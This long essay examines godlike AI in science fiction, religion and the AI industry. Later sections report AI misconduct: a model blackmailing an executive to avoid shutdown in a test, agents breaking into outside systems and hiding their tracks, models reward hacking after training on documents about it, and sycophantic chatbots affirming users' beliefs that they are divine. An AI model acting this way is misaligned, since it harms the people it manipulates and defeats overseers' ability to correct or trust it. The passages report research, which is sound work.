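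Half of these stories mix hope with fear, and scholars of religion have described a similar mixture. In *The Idea of the Holy* (1917), Otto described the experience of God as two opposite feelings at once. He called one the *mysterium tremendum*, the dread that people feel before something "wholly other", too great and strange for them to understand. He called the other the *fascinans*, the attraction of the same being as a source of salvation. Geraci (2007) argues in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* that characters in science fiction respond to intelligent machines with the same dread and attraction.

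Geraci, a historian of religions, joined an argument about a real robot. Anne Foerst, a theologian who had worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that people felt both fear and fascination in front of Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms. Two critics, Mary Gerhart and Allen Melvin Russell, objected that nobody feels this way about R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*. Geraci agreed that Foerst had little evidence and looked for evidence in fiction.

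Geraci found the mixture in films from *Metropolis* to *The Matrix*, and in several novelists. In Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy and quietly remove people who distrust them from positions of responsibility. One character calls this "horrible" and another "wonderful", and he thinks both are right. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and its sequels, a police force called the Turing Registry is ready to kill any AI that tries to free itself. One AI escapes by joining with its other half and spreading through the world's computer network. It later splits into several beings that take the names of Vodou gods and reward their worshippers.

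Geraci sees one difference between these machines and Otto's God, which is that the machine's "salvific power never trumps its threatening otherness". "The Last Question" looks like a counterexample, because AC saves people from old age and finally from the end of the universe, and no character ever fears it. Some readers may feel dread, but Geraci's evidence is how characters behave, and by that test "never" is too strong. AM is an exception in the other direction, because it threatens people and offers no salvation. Geraci says he isn't describing all science fiction, so neither case refutes his general comparison.

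A bigger weakness of the comparison is that people often fear things they need. Otto's dread is a special feeling, unlike the fear of a snarling dog, as Geraci himself explains. Yet in *Terminator 2*, one of his examples, the young John Connor feels the same kind of fear a dog inspires when he runs from a machine he thinks has come to kill him. Root, who worships Finch's Machine, comes much closer to Otto's description, as does Colossus's prediction that Forbin will feel awe and then love. In a comment on TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, an interview about the article, Geraci wrote that his findings about fiction are more informative about "our speculative lives" than about our practical ones.

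### Who gives in, and why

Hipple thinks that human groups tend to submit to any power they can't dispute, whether it belongs to a god or a computer, so his explanation applies even when the machine doesn't offer salvation. An obvious objection is that Ted defies AM and Caroline defies Prime Intellect. Forbin, Gladstone, Bakst and Finch also resist.

These rebels count only weakly against Hipple's thesis, because it is about groups. While Caroline fights, billions of others stay in Cyberspace without complaint, and a church is worshipping Colossus within five years of Forbin's defeat. Writers also need a character who resists, to create conflict. A rebellious hero is therefore weak evidence of what most people would do, and so is an obedient crowd, since the writer invented both.

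Hipple's thesis is weaker at explaining why people give in. Colossus rules by threats, but many of the other machines win people over with something they want. Jerrodd is proud to own his Microvac, not in awe of it. The cruciform offers eternal life, and CelestAI offers a happier world than the one outside. People would accept these gifts from a weak machine too. A brave person can defy a threat but may see no reason to defy a machine whose gifts they enjoy.

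### Redemption through machines

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for technology, including the kind of hope found in these stories, to the ninth century, when Christians began to connect the useful arts with redemption. They hoped that craft and invention would help people recover the godlike knowledge that Adam lost in the Fall.

Monasteries show what he had in mind. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Theology and Technology*, Benedictine and Cistercian monks pioneered the development of clocks, watermills and new farming methods, and their motto, "Pray and Work", gave manual labor a spiritual meaning. St Benedict's Rule told the monk in charge of supplies to treat tools like sacred vessels. Noble traced the same hope into the twentieth century. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be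 Thy Code* summarizes his chapter on AI, where he found researchers fixated on disembodied intelligence as a step toward personal immortality.

Reviewers doubted that religion explains as much as Noble claimed. The In Trust reviewer, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, thought he sometimes strained to fit everything into his pattern. The Metanexus reviewer raised a stronger objection, suggesting that people wanted better tools anyway and found religious reasons afterwards, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. Chinese engineering supports this objection, since Su Song built a huge water-driven astronomical clock in the eleventh century without any thought of Adam's lost knowledge. Noble could still be right that Christianity affected what Western inventors hoped their machines would do.

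Noble's account fits the hopeful stories better than the frightening ones. Asimov ends with the words of Genesis, and Williams ends with a naked couple on an empty Earth. But Noble wrote about people who want to regain their own divinity, while in most of these stories only the machine becomes divine. Maddie in *Pantheon* and Vinge's wish to become one of the gods himself match his account best. It doesn't explain why AM hates people. Biblical images prove little about a writer's hopes. Asimov and Ellison were atheists from Jewish families, and both could count on readers to recognize Genesis and Exodus. Noble wrote mainly about engineers, and their religious language is better evidence for his claim than any plot.

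In *Theology in AI Fiction*, the novelist and AI researcher Ada Hoffmann gives a simpler reason for the religious plots. People have always wondered what a greater being would want from them, and whether it would help, punish or ignore them. Those who can no longer ask this about traditional gods ask it about machines. This explains why the endings vary so much, but it would explain any ending equally well. Hoffmann also thinks it doesn't matter whether the stories are technically plausible. That is true for readers who only want to think about gods, but not for those who want to know what AI will do.

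### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, studied a much larger sample of 300 fictional and nonfictional works about AI. They identified four hopes, each with a matching fear, and all four pairs appear in the stories here.

| Hope | Matching fear | An example of both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality, or much longer lives | Inhumanity, the loss of one's identity | People who live on as ponies in CelestAI's world |
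| Ease, a life free of work | Obsolescence, when nobody needs one's work | The composer Ziller, who learns that a Mind could write his music |
| Gratification, the fulfillment of desires | Alienation, when people no longer need each other | AnneMarie, alone with the pleasure centers of her brain |
| Dominance, power over others | Uprising, when the machine turns on its owners | Colossus, which threatens the country that built it |

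Cave and Dihal argue that control connects each hope with its corresponding fear. This seems to mean that people can enjoy longer lives, leisure and power while they control the machine, and have reason to fear the same things when they don't. That fits Colossus, but in "The Last Question" and the Culture novels people have no control left and still get most of what they hoped for, so alignment matters more than control in those stories.

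In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Dihal explains why it is hard to control a machine that could fulfill people's hopes for AI. The qualities it would need to fulfill them would also let it refuse. A pocket calculator lacks these qualities, so it can neither cure old age nor refuse a request.

The eight categories also leave out harm to nonhumans, because they are all about what happens to people. Prime Intellect shuts down four hundred living worlds and CelestAI takes inhabited planets apart, yet the humans in both stories lose nothing by it. The list has still been useful outside literature, as the basis of a public survey called *Scary Robots*.

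### A portrait of companies

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the dangerous machine is modeled on a business. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it decides to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argues that technologists find this believable because they already work for organizations like it. Startups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors, and they ignore the damage. He says a superintelligence could just as well be a kind genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems, but Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism".

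Some of the later stories fit this reading. CelestAI grows out of a toy company's product, and the companies in *Pantheon* treat uploaded minds as property. But most of the older machines belong to governments. Colossus and AM are weapons, and the Multivac of 1958 plans the whole economy. The Machine and Samaritan come from the surveillance that followed the September 11 attacks. Chiang's idea covers more of the stories if it is broadened to say that writers model the machine on whatever institution of their time seems most powerful and least answerable to ordinary people.

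The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AIs may behave alike, because both pursue a goal without regard for anything else people value. But he argued that this resemblance is not evidence against the risk, just as the resemblance between fusion power plants and stars is not evidence that fusion power will never exist. He also pointed out that the theory came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up only later.

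Alexander is right about the risk, and Chiang may still be right about why the story appeals to certain people. But Chiang's own example weakens his argument about AI itself. He finds it strange that a brilliant machine would never question whether its plan was a good idea, yet he also says that company leaders are capable of such insight and that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If an organization full of thoughtful people can do harm in this way, a thoughtful machine could too.

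### Why there is usually one machine

Writers may also invent machine gods for a practical reason. A story needs a character who wants something, and a computer with a voice and a will can argue with the hero in a way that a failing power grid can't. The basic plot also works at any length. *The computer in science fiction* retells "Answer" as a four-sentence joke, then describes two-hour films and novels with the same plot.

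Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, describes a turning point common to films from *2001* to *Ex Machina*, when the machine starts to pursue its own purposes and its makers lose control. He thinks mainstream science fiction has encouraged people to see technology as something that "either serves us or enslaves us". This turning point gives filmmakers a climax, but "The Last Question" has no such moment.

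Longer stories also tend to have more machines. "Answer", the shortest, has one machine at the end. *Person of Interest* has two in five seasons, the four Hyperion novels have three factions of AIs, and the ten Culture books have a society of Minds that plot against one another. It seems more likely that short stories have no room for a second machine than that writers believe intelligence must always gather into a single mind. If they believed that, the long stories would have only one machine too.

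### Stories from elsewhere

The stories in the opening table are all in English, and most of their writers come from countries with a Christian background. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has a similar bias. The only literally godlike computer it lists from outside the United States is in *Larger than Life* (1960), by the Italian writer Dino Buzzati.

In the Farsight interview *Deus in Machina*, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces the idea of a godlike AI mainly to Western European Protestantism. She thinks it relies on a simplified God defined by unlimited knowledge and power. An AI that keeps learning fits that definition easily, but it would be harder to match with a Hindu goddess such as Durga, who has a more specific character. Singler also mentions Hindus who connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, whom they expect to restore the world at the end of the present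 age.

In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a supercomputer to help it win wars. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* notes that the computer stops cooperating because it considers war illogical. It then lectures on the limits of the human mind and finally falls silent. Golem offers no salvation and threatens nobody, so Geraci's mixture is missing. It also gives no orders to submit to. Religion can't explain the difference, because Poland is a strongly Catholic country. Lem doubted that a mind so far above ours would take much interest in us.

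Osamu Tezuka's manga *Phoenix: Future* (1967–1968) begins more like *Colossus*. Computers govern the last human cities, which are underground, and a quarrel between two of them leads to a nuclear war that ends civilization. The Phoenix, an immortal bird, has given a young man named Masato eternal life. He outlives everyone and waits billions of years while life evolves again, until new humans appear and begin repeating the old mistakes. The universe begins again in Asimov's story too, but there a machine waits and the new beginning solves a problem, while Tezuka has a human being wait and treats the cycle itself as the problem. Tezuka's version is closer to Buddhist ideas of rebirth than to the redemption that Noble describes.

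### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, objects to using any such story to predict the future. He describes people who hear about advanced AI and ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They don't believe the film, but they reason as if its events had happened on another planet. He once made the same mistake. Someone had used a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* to argue that linking brains with computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending a fictional character.

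Yudkowsky's main argument is that a forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist has to choose every detail, and each choice makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with a one-in-four chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will look like *Colossus* has picked one possibility out of a million without any evidence for it. Writers also choose what is exciting. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films never show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win.

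The table has five stories with a mainly frightening tone and two with a mainly hopeful one, but these counts are not evidence of how likely either future is. A story can still expose a flaw in a plan. For example, CelestAI's consent rule lets it ask again after every refusal, and any real rule with the same wording would have the same flaw. But Iceman's story is not evidence of how often a real machine would exploit that flaw.

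Cave and Dihal argue that imagined AI, however unrealistic, can also influence how people develop and regulate real AI. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Asimov's laws, which she calls "a storytelling device". Asimov needed the laws to cause trouble so that he had stories to tell.

### The AI that people built

Writers who did not portray AI as a god came closer to the AI that now exists. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) scored well-known stories on how closely they match AI's development. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) scored highest, with 65 points. Its main characters work for a company that sells digital pets and spend years teaching and correcting the pets. Then the company fails, the software platform ages, and the owners struggle to pay to move their pets to a new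 platform.

Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* came fourth, partly because of how Mike learns to be funny. Two people sort his jokes, and he works out the rule from their judgments, much as developers now train language models on human ratings. When the two disagree, Mike tends to side with the one he has just met, and Yu suspects he may be telling her what she wants to hear.

None of the top five machines becomes a god, and none makes a scientific discovery, as AC does at the end of "The Last Question". The writers who most accurately described the work of building AI therefore missed one of its most important results. Yu found no story from before 2017 that clearly describes attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models, and none that predicted how quickly chatbots would lead to agents that discover new mathematics.

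Real AI also isn't a single machine, since several companies train competing models and each model runs as many copies at once. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects the picture of a "single, titanic mind" and predicts that intelligence will grow through many agents and people working together. It cites evidence that primate intelligence grew with group size rather than the difficulty of the habitat, and that AI models learned, without being taught, to reason through something like a discussion among different points of view.

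In the stories too, the single machine often starts as several that link up, so the real disagreement is about whether many systems would stay separate. Competition and different owners help keep them apart. But copies of a model share its flaws, so a thousand agents may be much less varied than a thousand people and could all make the same mistake at once.

*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) warns that people who imagine AI as one complete intelligence may act as if the singularity had already happened, and hand important decisions to systems that are still limited and brittle. In "The Last Question", people can safely rely on the computer partly because it admits six times that it doesn't know the answer, whereas a language model that doesn't know an answer sometimes makes one up.

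## The god comparison among AI builders, churches and critics

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future, a church whose stated mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (Valentino, 2024) describes him as the first person to promote AI as God and register a church for it. An essayist for the University of Chicago Divinity School noticed that "realization" could mean either discovering an existing god or building one.

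Anthony Levandowski meant to build a god. Wired revealed his church in 2017, and Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) repeats his remark from that time that what people are going to create "will effectively be a god". He told Wired that he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or hurricanes, but he asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. His god needs only intelligence, whereas the computer in Brown's "Answer" proves itself with lightning.

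Levandowski expected the machine to take over. The church's website spoke of a "peaceful and respectful transition of who is in charge of the planet", and he hoped that the machine would treat people as respected elders and look after them. The church was therefore a kind of early diplomacy, since a machine that people treated well before it had power might treat them well afterwards. This assumes that the machine will care how people treated it, which nobody knows how to ensure.

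Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, soon after his conviction for stealing trade secrets from Google. President Trump pardoned him shortly afterwards, and Levandowski restarted the church in 2023. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* reports his own count of "a couple thousand people". By then he was describing AI more as believers describe God. Religion Watch's *On/File* quotes him as expecting it to "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and perhaps to guide people.

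### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko argued on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky had founded for discussions of rationality and AI, that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who knew about it and did not help to build it. Such a machine would one day save enormous numbers of lives, so more people would die with every day of delay, and the machine would wish that people in the past had hurried. It couldn't send them a message, but they could imagine it and guess what it would do. If they expected it to punish them for not helping, they would work harder. The machine would therefore have a reason to be a machine that punishes, and might torture simulated copies of people who were long dead.

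The threat works only on people who have heard of it, so if the argument was sound, the post endangered its readers. Readers named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the monster that kills with a look. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years, which made it famous. He later explained that he hadn't accepted the argument but was angry that Roko had promptly published an idea he believed was dangerous.

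The story of Roko's machine recreates hell without assuming a god. It has a judge, punishment after death and a special guilt for those who heard the message and ignored it. Ellison's AM also tortures people without end, but out of hatred, while Roko's machine is supposed to be doing good. Roko's machine also has to rely on people's imagination, whereas the machine god in the Hyperion novels can send the Shrike back through time to force a response.

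Most people who have studied the argument reject it, and the simplest reason is that punishment would come too late. Once the machine exists, everyone has already helped or not, so torturing those who didn't would use up resources and change nothing. Their belief about the machine is what influenced them, and it would have been the same whether or not the machine carried out the threat.

Roko had an answer to this. Some decision theorists, Yudkowsky among them, think an agent should choose as if its choice also determined every accurate prediction of it. If people in 2010 could predict the machine accurately, their predictions would reflect its choice to punish, and the threat would be real. But nobody could predict a superintelligence in that much detail. Roko's readers got their picture of it from a forum post, which would have read the same whatever the machine later did. A reader can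 also decide never to give in to such threats, and a machine that foresaw this would gain nothing by making them.

The argument also considers only one of many possible machines. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a machine that punishes people who failed to help build it, and the same chance of one like AM, which punishes people for building it. Then helping doesn't reduce anyone's risk of punishment. The chances needn't be equal, but nobody has any evidence for a difference. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same weakness because it gives no reason to choose one god over another.

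The basilisk is still useful as a warning about literal goals. A machine whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible might accept torture if it really did save lives sooner, and most people wouldn't call such a machine benevolent.

### Demons, boot programs and Banks

Elon Musk's best-known religious comparison likens AI to a demon rather than a god. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits a line from a talk he gave in 2014. In the same talk, Musk recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and can't. Musk has since become one of the main builders of AI.

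By December 2026, Musk was talking about gods. In the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet, the host Liel Leibovitz asked him why anyone who doesn't believe in creation should rank human consciousness above a very advanced AI. Giatti's *Were humans created in God's image?* reports that Musk saw a "good chance" that God did create humans in his image. Musk added that Tesla is making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in the image of humans, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods." In a preview of the episode, he also suggested that people may eventually worship AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026). He was predicting this, not recommending it, and members of Levandowski's church have already worshipped AI on a small scale.

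The two remarks put people on opposite ends of the relationship. Musk seems to expect the robots' reverence to be brief, if it happens at all. In a Chinese translation of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects machine intelligence to exceed all biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more. He says humans may be only its boot program, the small piece of code that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He hopes the superintelligence will watch over humanity, and he wants copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case it doesn't.

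He also offered a goal for it, to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This repairs the worst omission of the First Law, which gave freedom no weight. But total freedom can rise while some people lose all of theirs. If the machine found that one person in a hundred greatly restricted everyone else, locking up those eighty million people could increase the total. Samaritan in *Person of Interest* removes troublesome people on much the same reasoning. The machine would also have to decide what counts as an action and how to compare a walk in the park with running for office.

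Musk credits Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) with pulling him out of a gloomy period at about twelve, when he was reading Schopenhauer and Nietzsche. In the novel, a supercomputer works out that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Asimov's computer, by contrast, is given a clear question and can't answer it for most of the story. Musk took from Adams that the hard part is asking the right question, and that more minds, spread more widely, are more likely to find it.

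Musk also retold his quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. When Musk worried about losing control of AI, Page called him a "speciesist", and Musk says he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In a 2023 television interview, he said that Page wanted to build a "digital god". This is Musk's description of a rival, so it is poor evidence of what Page thinks.

Banks's novels have been the most popular model among the heads of AI companies. Musk named SpaceX's rocket-landing drone ships after ships in the Culture. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has recommended *Consider Phlebas*, an odd choice for an AI builder because its hero fights the Culture for surrendering to machines. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used *The Player of Games* in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) to argue that fairness and cooperation can win even in a game designed by a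 ruthless empire, though he didn't dwell on the fact that the player is blackmailed into taking part.

These readers admire the outcome Banks describes in the Culture. He could state that the Minds' designers gave them a taste for human company, while Amodei and Hassabis would have to find out how to do it. In the same essay, Amodei called it "dangerous to view practical technological goals in essentially religious terms" and said he disliked executives who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation.

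### A god or a creature

His own company was then accused of doing something similar. Elizabeth Dias's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune from the New York Times, describes months of private meetings between Anthropic and dozens of religious thinkers, many of whom had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who grew up among evangelicals and later left Christianity, wanted to learn how the company might use old moral traditions to teach its AI, Claude, to choose good. He also wanted his guests to consider that Claude might be conscious.

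Rabbi Mois Navon worked as a computer engineer before writing a dissertation about the ethics of conscious machines. At a dinner in April 2026, he listened to Olah and his colleagues and concluded, "They're relating to it like a conscious being". Dias interviewed twenty of the religious and philosophical thinkers involved. Many had come as skeptics, and many left ready to take the question of machine consciousness seriously. This shows that Olah is persuasive, but the participants heard the case from a company with an interest in the answer. Anthropic described its aim as protecting humanity, and to some participants it also seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude.

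People at these meetings asked whether Claude might be a creature, something its makers could wrong, and nobody seems to have called it a god. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Altman* that Olah even considered having models make a Catholic-style confession, as a sinner would, to admit mistakes and shape how they behave later.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, objected four days after the Times published its report. He wrote on X that he was "very uncomfortable" about people who ascribe "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models, and called it a real safety issue. He didn't name anyone. Berkowitz took the post as a veiled shot at Anthropic, while IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Warns Against 'Religious Force' in AI* (2026) connected it to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, which had described Jesus as the Son of God at a user's request. Berkowitz's reading fits the timing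 better, and Grok wasn't claiming any authority of its own by repeating a Christian belief on request.

Altman conflated two things, though. People can surrender their judgment to a machine without any religious feeling, as Uyar's calculator users do, and they can wonder whether a machine has feelings without obeying it. Altman has also used grand language himself, telling the Financial Times in 2023 that OpenAI's real product was "magic intelligence in the sky".

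Other researchers object to treating AI as a creature with moral standing as much as to treating it as a god. Jon Barron, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was disturbed by colleagues who "elevate the moral standing of checkpoints and harnesses", meaning saved copies of a model and the software around it. He hoped the rest of "Team Meatbag" would focus on helping actual humans.

### An idol that answers

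The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI issued by two of its departments and approved by Pope Francis, warns that people who have drifted away from God may turn to AI for meaning. It says that substituting "an artifact of human making" for God is idolatry. Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces the central passage.

The Psalms mock idols that have mouths but can't speak. The Vatican, in a paragraph that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, wrote that AI can speak, or at least gives the illusion of it, and so may be "even more seductive than traditional idols". It argued that because people made AI from human writing, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity and become slaves to their own work.

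In the Vatican's view, a machine that people worship is an idol because people made it, however powerful it is. One of the note's footnotes adds that even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". By this standard the Sect that worships Colossus is guilty of idolatry, even though Colossus can destroy cities. The argument gives believers a clear reason not to worship such a machine, but it doesn't address whether to fear it. There the note turns to responsibility instead, quoting the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine", as people in "The Last Question" do for ten trillion years.

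Pope Leo XIV has made AI a main subject of his papacy, mostly as a matter of human dignity. He signed the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican published it ten days later, with Olah among the guests at the launch. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, reports that Olah saw an advance copy and proposed withdrawing because of what it said about AI consciousness. Before the event he also tried to persuade the pope's advisers to take conscious machines more seriously. The pope did not change his position, and in October he told the Church to stand with artists because "Algorithms lack the spark of humanity."

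Some American pastors are less measured. In *AI Has a God Problem*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, Higgins (2026) visits a Baptist church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, whose pastor, Joseph Hutchinson, preached on the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson, who is 74 and has preached for some fifty years, says that people bring him more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy. He says such sermons are persuasive because the more people predict doom, the more his listeners conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. Some churchgoers therefore take AI researchers' forecasts of catastrophe as the fulfillment of a prophecy.

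A single church is weak evidence about American pastors in general, but Higgins sees enough of this to call it a new political risk for OpenAI and Anthropic, on top of local anger about data centers. That risk matters for the critics' main charge that talk of gods is good for business.

### Who gains from the comparison

James O'Sullivan made that charge in *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He argues that the picture of a godlike machine serves the people who build AI. It draws attention to a hypothetical future and away from what AI already does to workers and to people judged by automated systems. It also makes ordinary regulation look petty, and makes the few companies that understand the machine seem the only ones fit to handle it.

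In *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, a Washington Post essay, Shullenberger (2026) focuses more on belief than on profit. He compares Silicon Valley to the "burned-over district", the part of western New York that repeated religious revivals swept through in the early nineteenth century, and he likens the race between AI companies to a feud between sects. He thinks the industry used to care about means and now cares about ultimate ends. His main example is Yudkowsky, who as a teenager called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

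Shullenberger's contrast between a secular past and a religious present is too sharp. He begins with IBM's cheerful pavilion at the 1964 World's Fair, but Noble found hopes of immortality among the early AI researchers as well. Yudkowsky's story also fits the argument poorly. He gave up his early creed when he concluded that a more intelligent machine would not automatically be a better one. He then worked for about two decades on how to make a superintelligence safe, and only in the 2020s began campaigning to stop people from building one. He changed his mind for a reason that anyone can check, though this doesn't refute Shullenberger, since people leave religions too.

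In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein recalls a joke that sums up the faith better than either essay. His teacher Sherwin Wine, a rabbi who didn't believe in God, liked to add, "I never said there wouldn't be one in the future."

O'Sullivan is right that the language can be useful to the builders. An investor who believes one company will own something like a god should be willing to pay almost any price for a share of it. But the fear of losing control of machines is older than the companies. In 1951 Turing said he expected machines to take control, in 1960 Wiener warned about badly chosen purposes, and in 1965 Good described the intelligence explosion. None of them had an AI product to sell. Their arguments require only a machine that pursues a goal competently and has a reason to avoid interruption, not a god.

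In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models from several companies control of an email account in a made-up firm. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of the runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is not good evidence of how often this would happen in an office. The experiment does show that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone suggesting it. Dias mentions that AI agents from one of Anthropic's rivals broke into computer systems outside the laboratory and covered their tracks.

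The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies had trouble containing or controlling those models in internal tests. Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop.

Critics could reasonably suspect that a company calls its product "too dangerous to sell" because the claim is good advertising. But that is a weak explanation for employees who want to halt the work that pays them, and the pastors show that a frightened public is at least as likely to turn on the industry as to admire it. O'Sullivan's charge is more convincing against people who use the danger to ask for money or exemption from rules than against people who ask to be stopped.

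### Models that have read the stories

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including these stories, essays about them and a good deal of scripture, and some of it reappears in what they write. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no particular task. They nearly always turned to consciousness, and then often to gratitude, cosmic unity and Sanskrit, until the copies were exchanging little more than symbols and silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that the conversations drift into and then don't leave. Even when researchers gave the model a task, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

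A likely cause is that each copy picks up the other's tone and strengthens it a little, so neither has to start with much of a religious leaning. If every turn made the mood 10 percent more mystical, it would be about 117 times as strong after 50 turns (1.1^50). The result also sounds more like the merging of minds in "The Last Question" than like the computer in "Answer", because the copies celebrate being one and don't claim to rule anybody.

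The same thing can happen between a person and a chatbot. In May 2025 Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners had come to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that they had a cosmic mission or that the chatbot was divine. A model that tends to agree with its users will agree with these beliefs too. Altman's worry about surrendered judgment is justified in these cases, where an agreeable chatbot was enough, without a church or a superintelligence.

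The more serious concern is that models learn how to behave from stories in which machines behave badly. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that science fiction about rebellious AIs might shape what a model expects of itself. A language model learns to continue text. If most of the text about AIs shows them deceiving their makers, the model learns to expect deception from an AI, and developers then train it to play one.

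Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating on its training tasks, without giving examples of how to do it. Models trained on these documents cheated more, and models trained on documents with the opposite message cheated less. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the most extreme cheating.

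Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models (6.9 billion parameters) almost from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models trained on more documents about misbehaving AIs made more misaligned choices when tested on what they would do in various situations. More documents about well-behaved AIs cut the share of such choices from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't erase them.

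The researchers wrote artificial documents for both experiments and used many of them. Neither study measured the effect of a few copies of *Colossus* among trillions of words, which may be very small. Models of 6.9 billion parameters are also far smaller than the ones people use now. But the experiments show that what people write about AI can change how an AI acts, which was only a guess when Asimov was writing.

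They also suggest a better remedy than asking novelists to write more hopeful stories. Developers can leave the frightening stories in the training data and add many more about machines that behave well. They would still have to decide which machines qualify. The computer in "Answer" kills a man who reaches for its off switch, so it is easy to exclude. AC tells the truth, keeps its promises and never harms anyone, so a developer might well include it as an example of good conduct. But a model that learned from AC would also learn that a good machine can act without an order, long after anyone could have stopped it.

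## What the public expects of superintelligence

Pollsters rarely ask the public whether they expect a machine to become a god. They usually ask about jobs, safety and the pace of AI development. Studies of social media posts and a few psychology experiments address the subject more directly, but they cover far fewer people.

### Blessed by the algorithm

In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice president at Twitter, posted a remark he had overheard from a Lyft driver: "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Lyft's software decides which driver gets which passenger, and drivers can't see how it chooses. Singler (2020), in *Blessed by the algorithm*, searched for the phrase with Twitter's tool Tweetdeck, found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019, and sorted them by hand into seven types. Nineteen tweets fit two types, so they count twice in this table.

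| Subject of the tweet | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being blessed, with no reason given | 55 | "Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm" |
| The success of one's own posts | 40 | A post with 10,000 views |
| Gig work | 36 | Replies to Coleman's story about the driver |
| Good or bad recommendations | 29 | A run of good music on YouTube |
| Religion | 26 | "All hail the Algorithm!" |
| Complaints | 10 | A day without a blessing |
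| Science fiction | 4 | The computer that seizes power in the film *I, Robot* (2004) |

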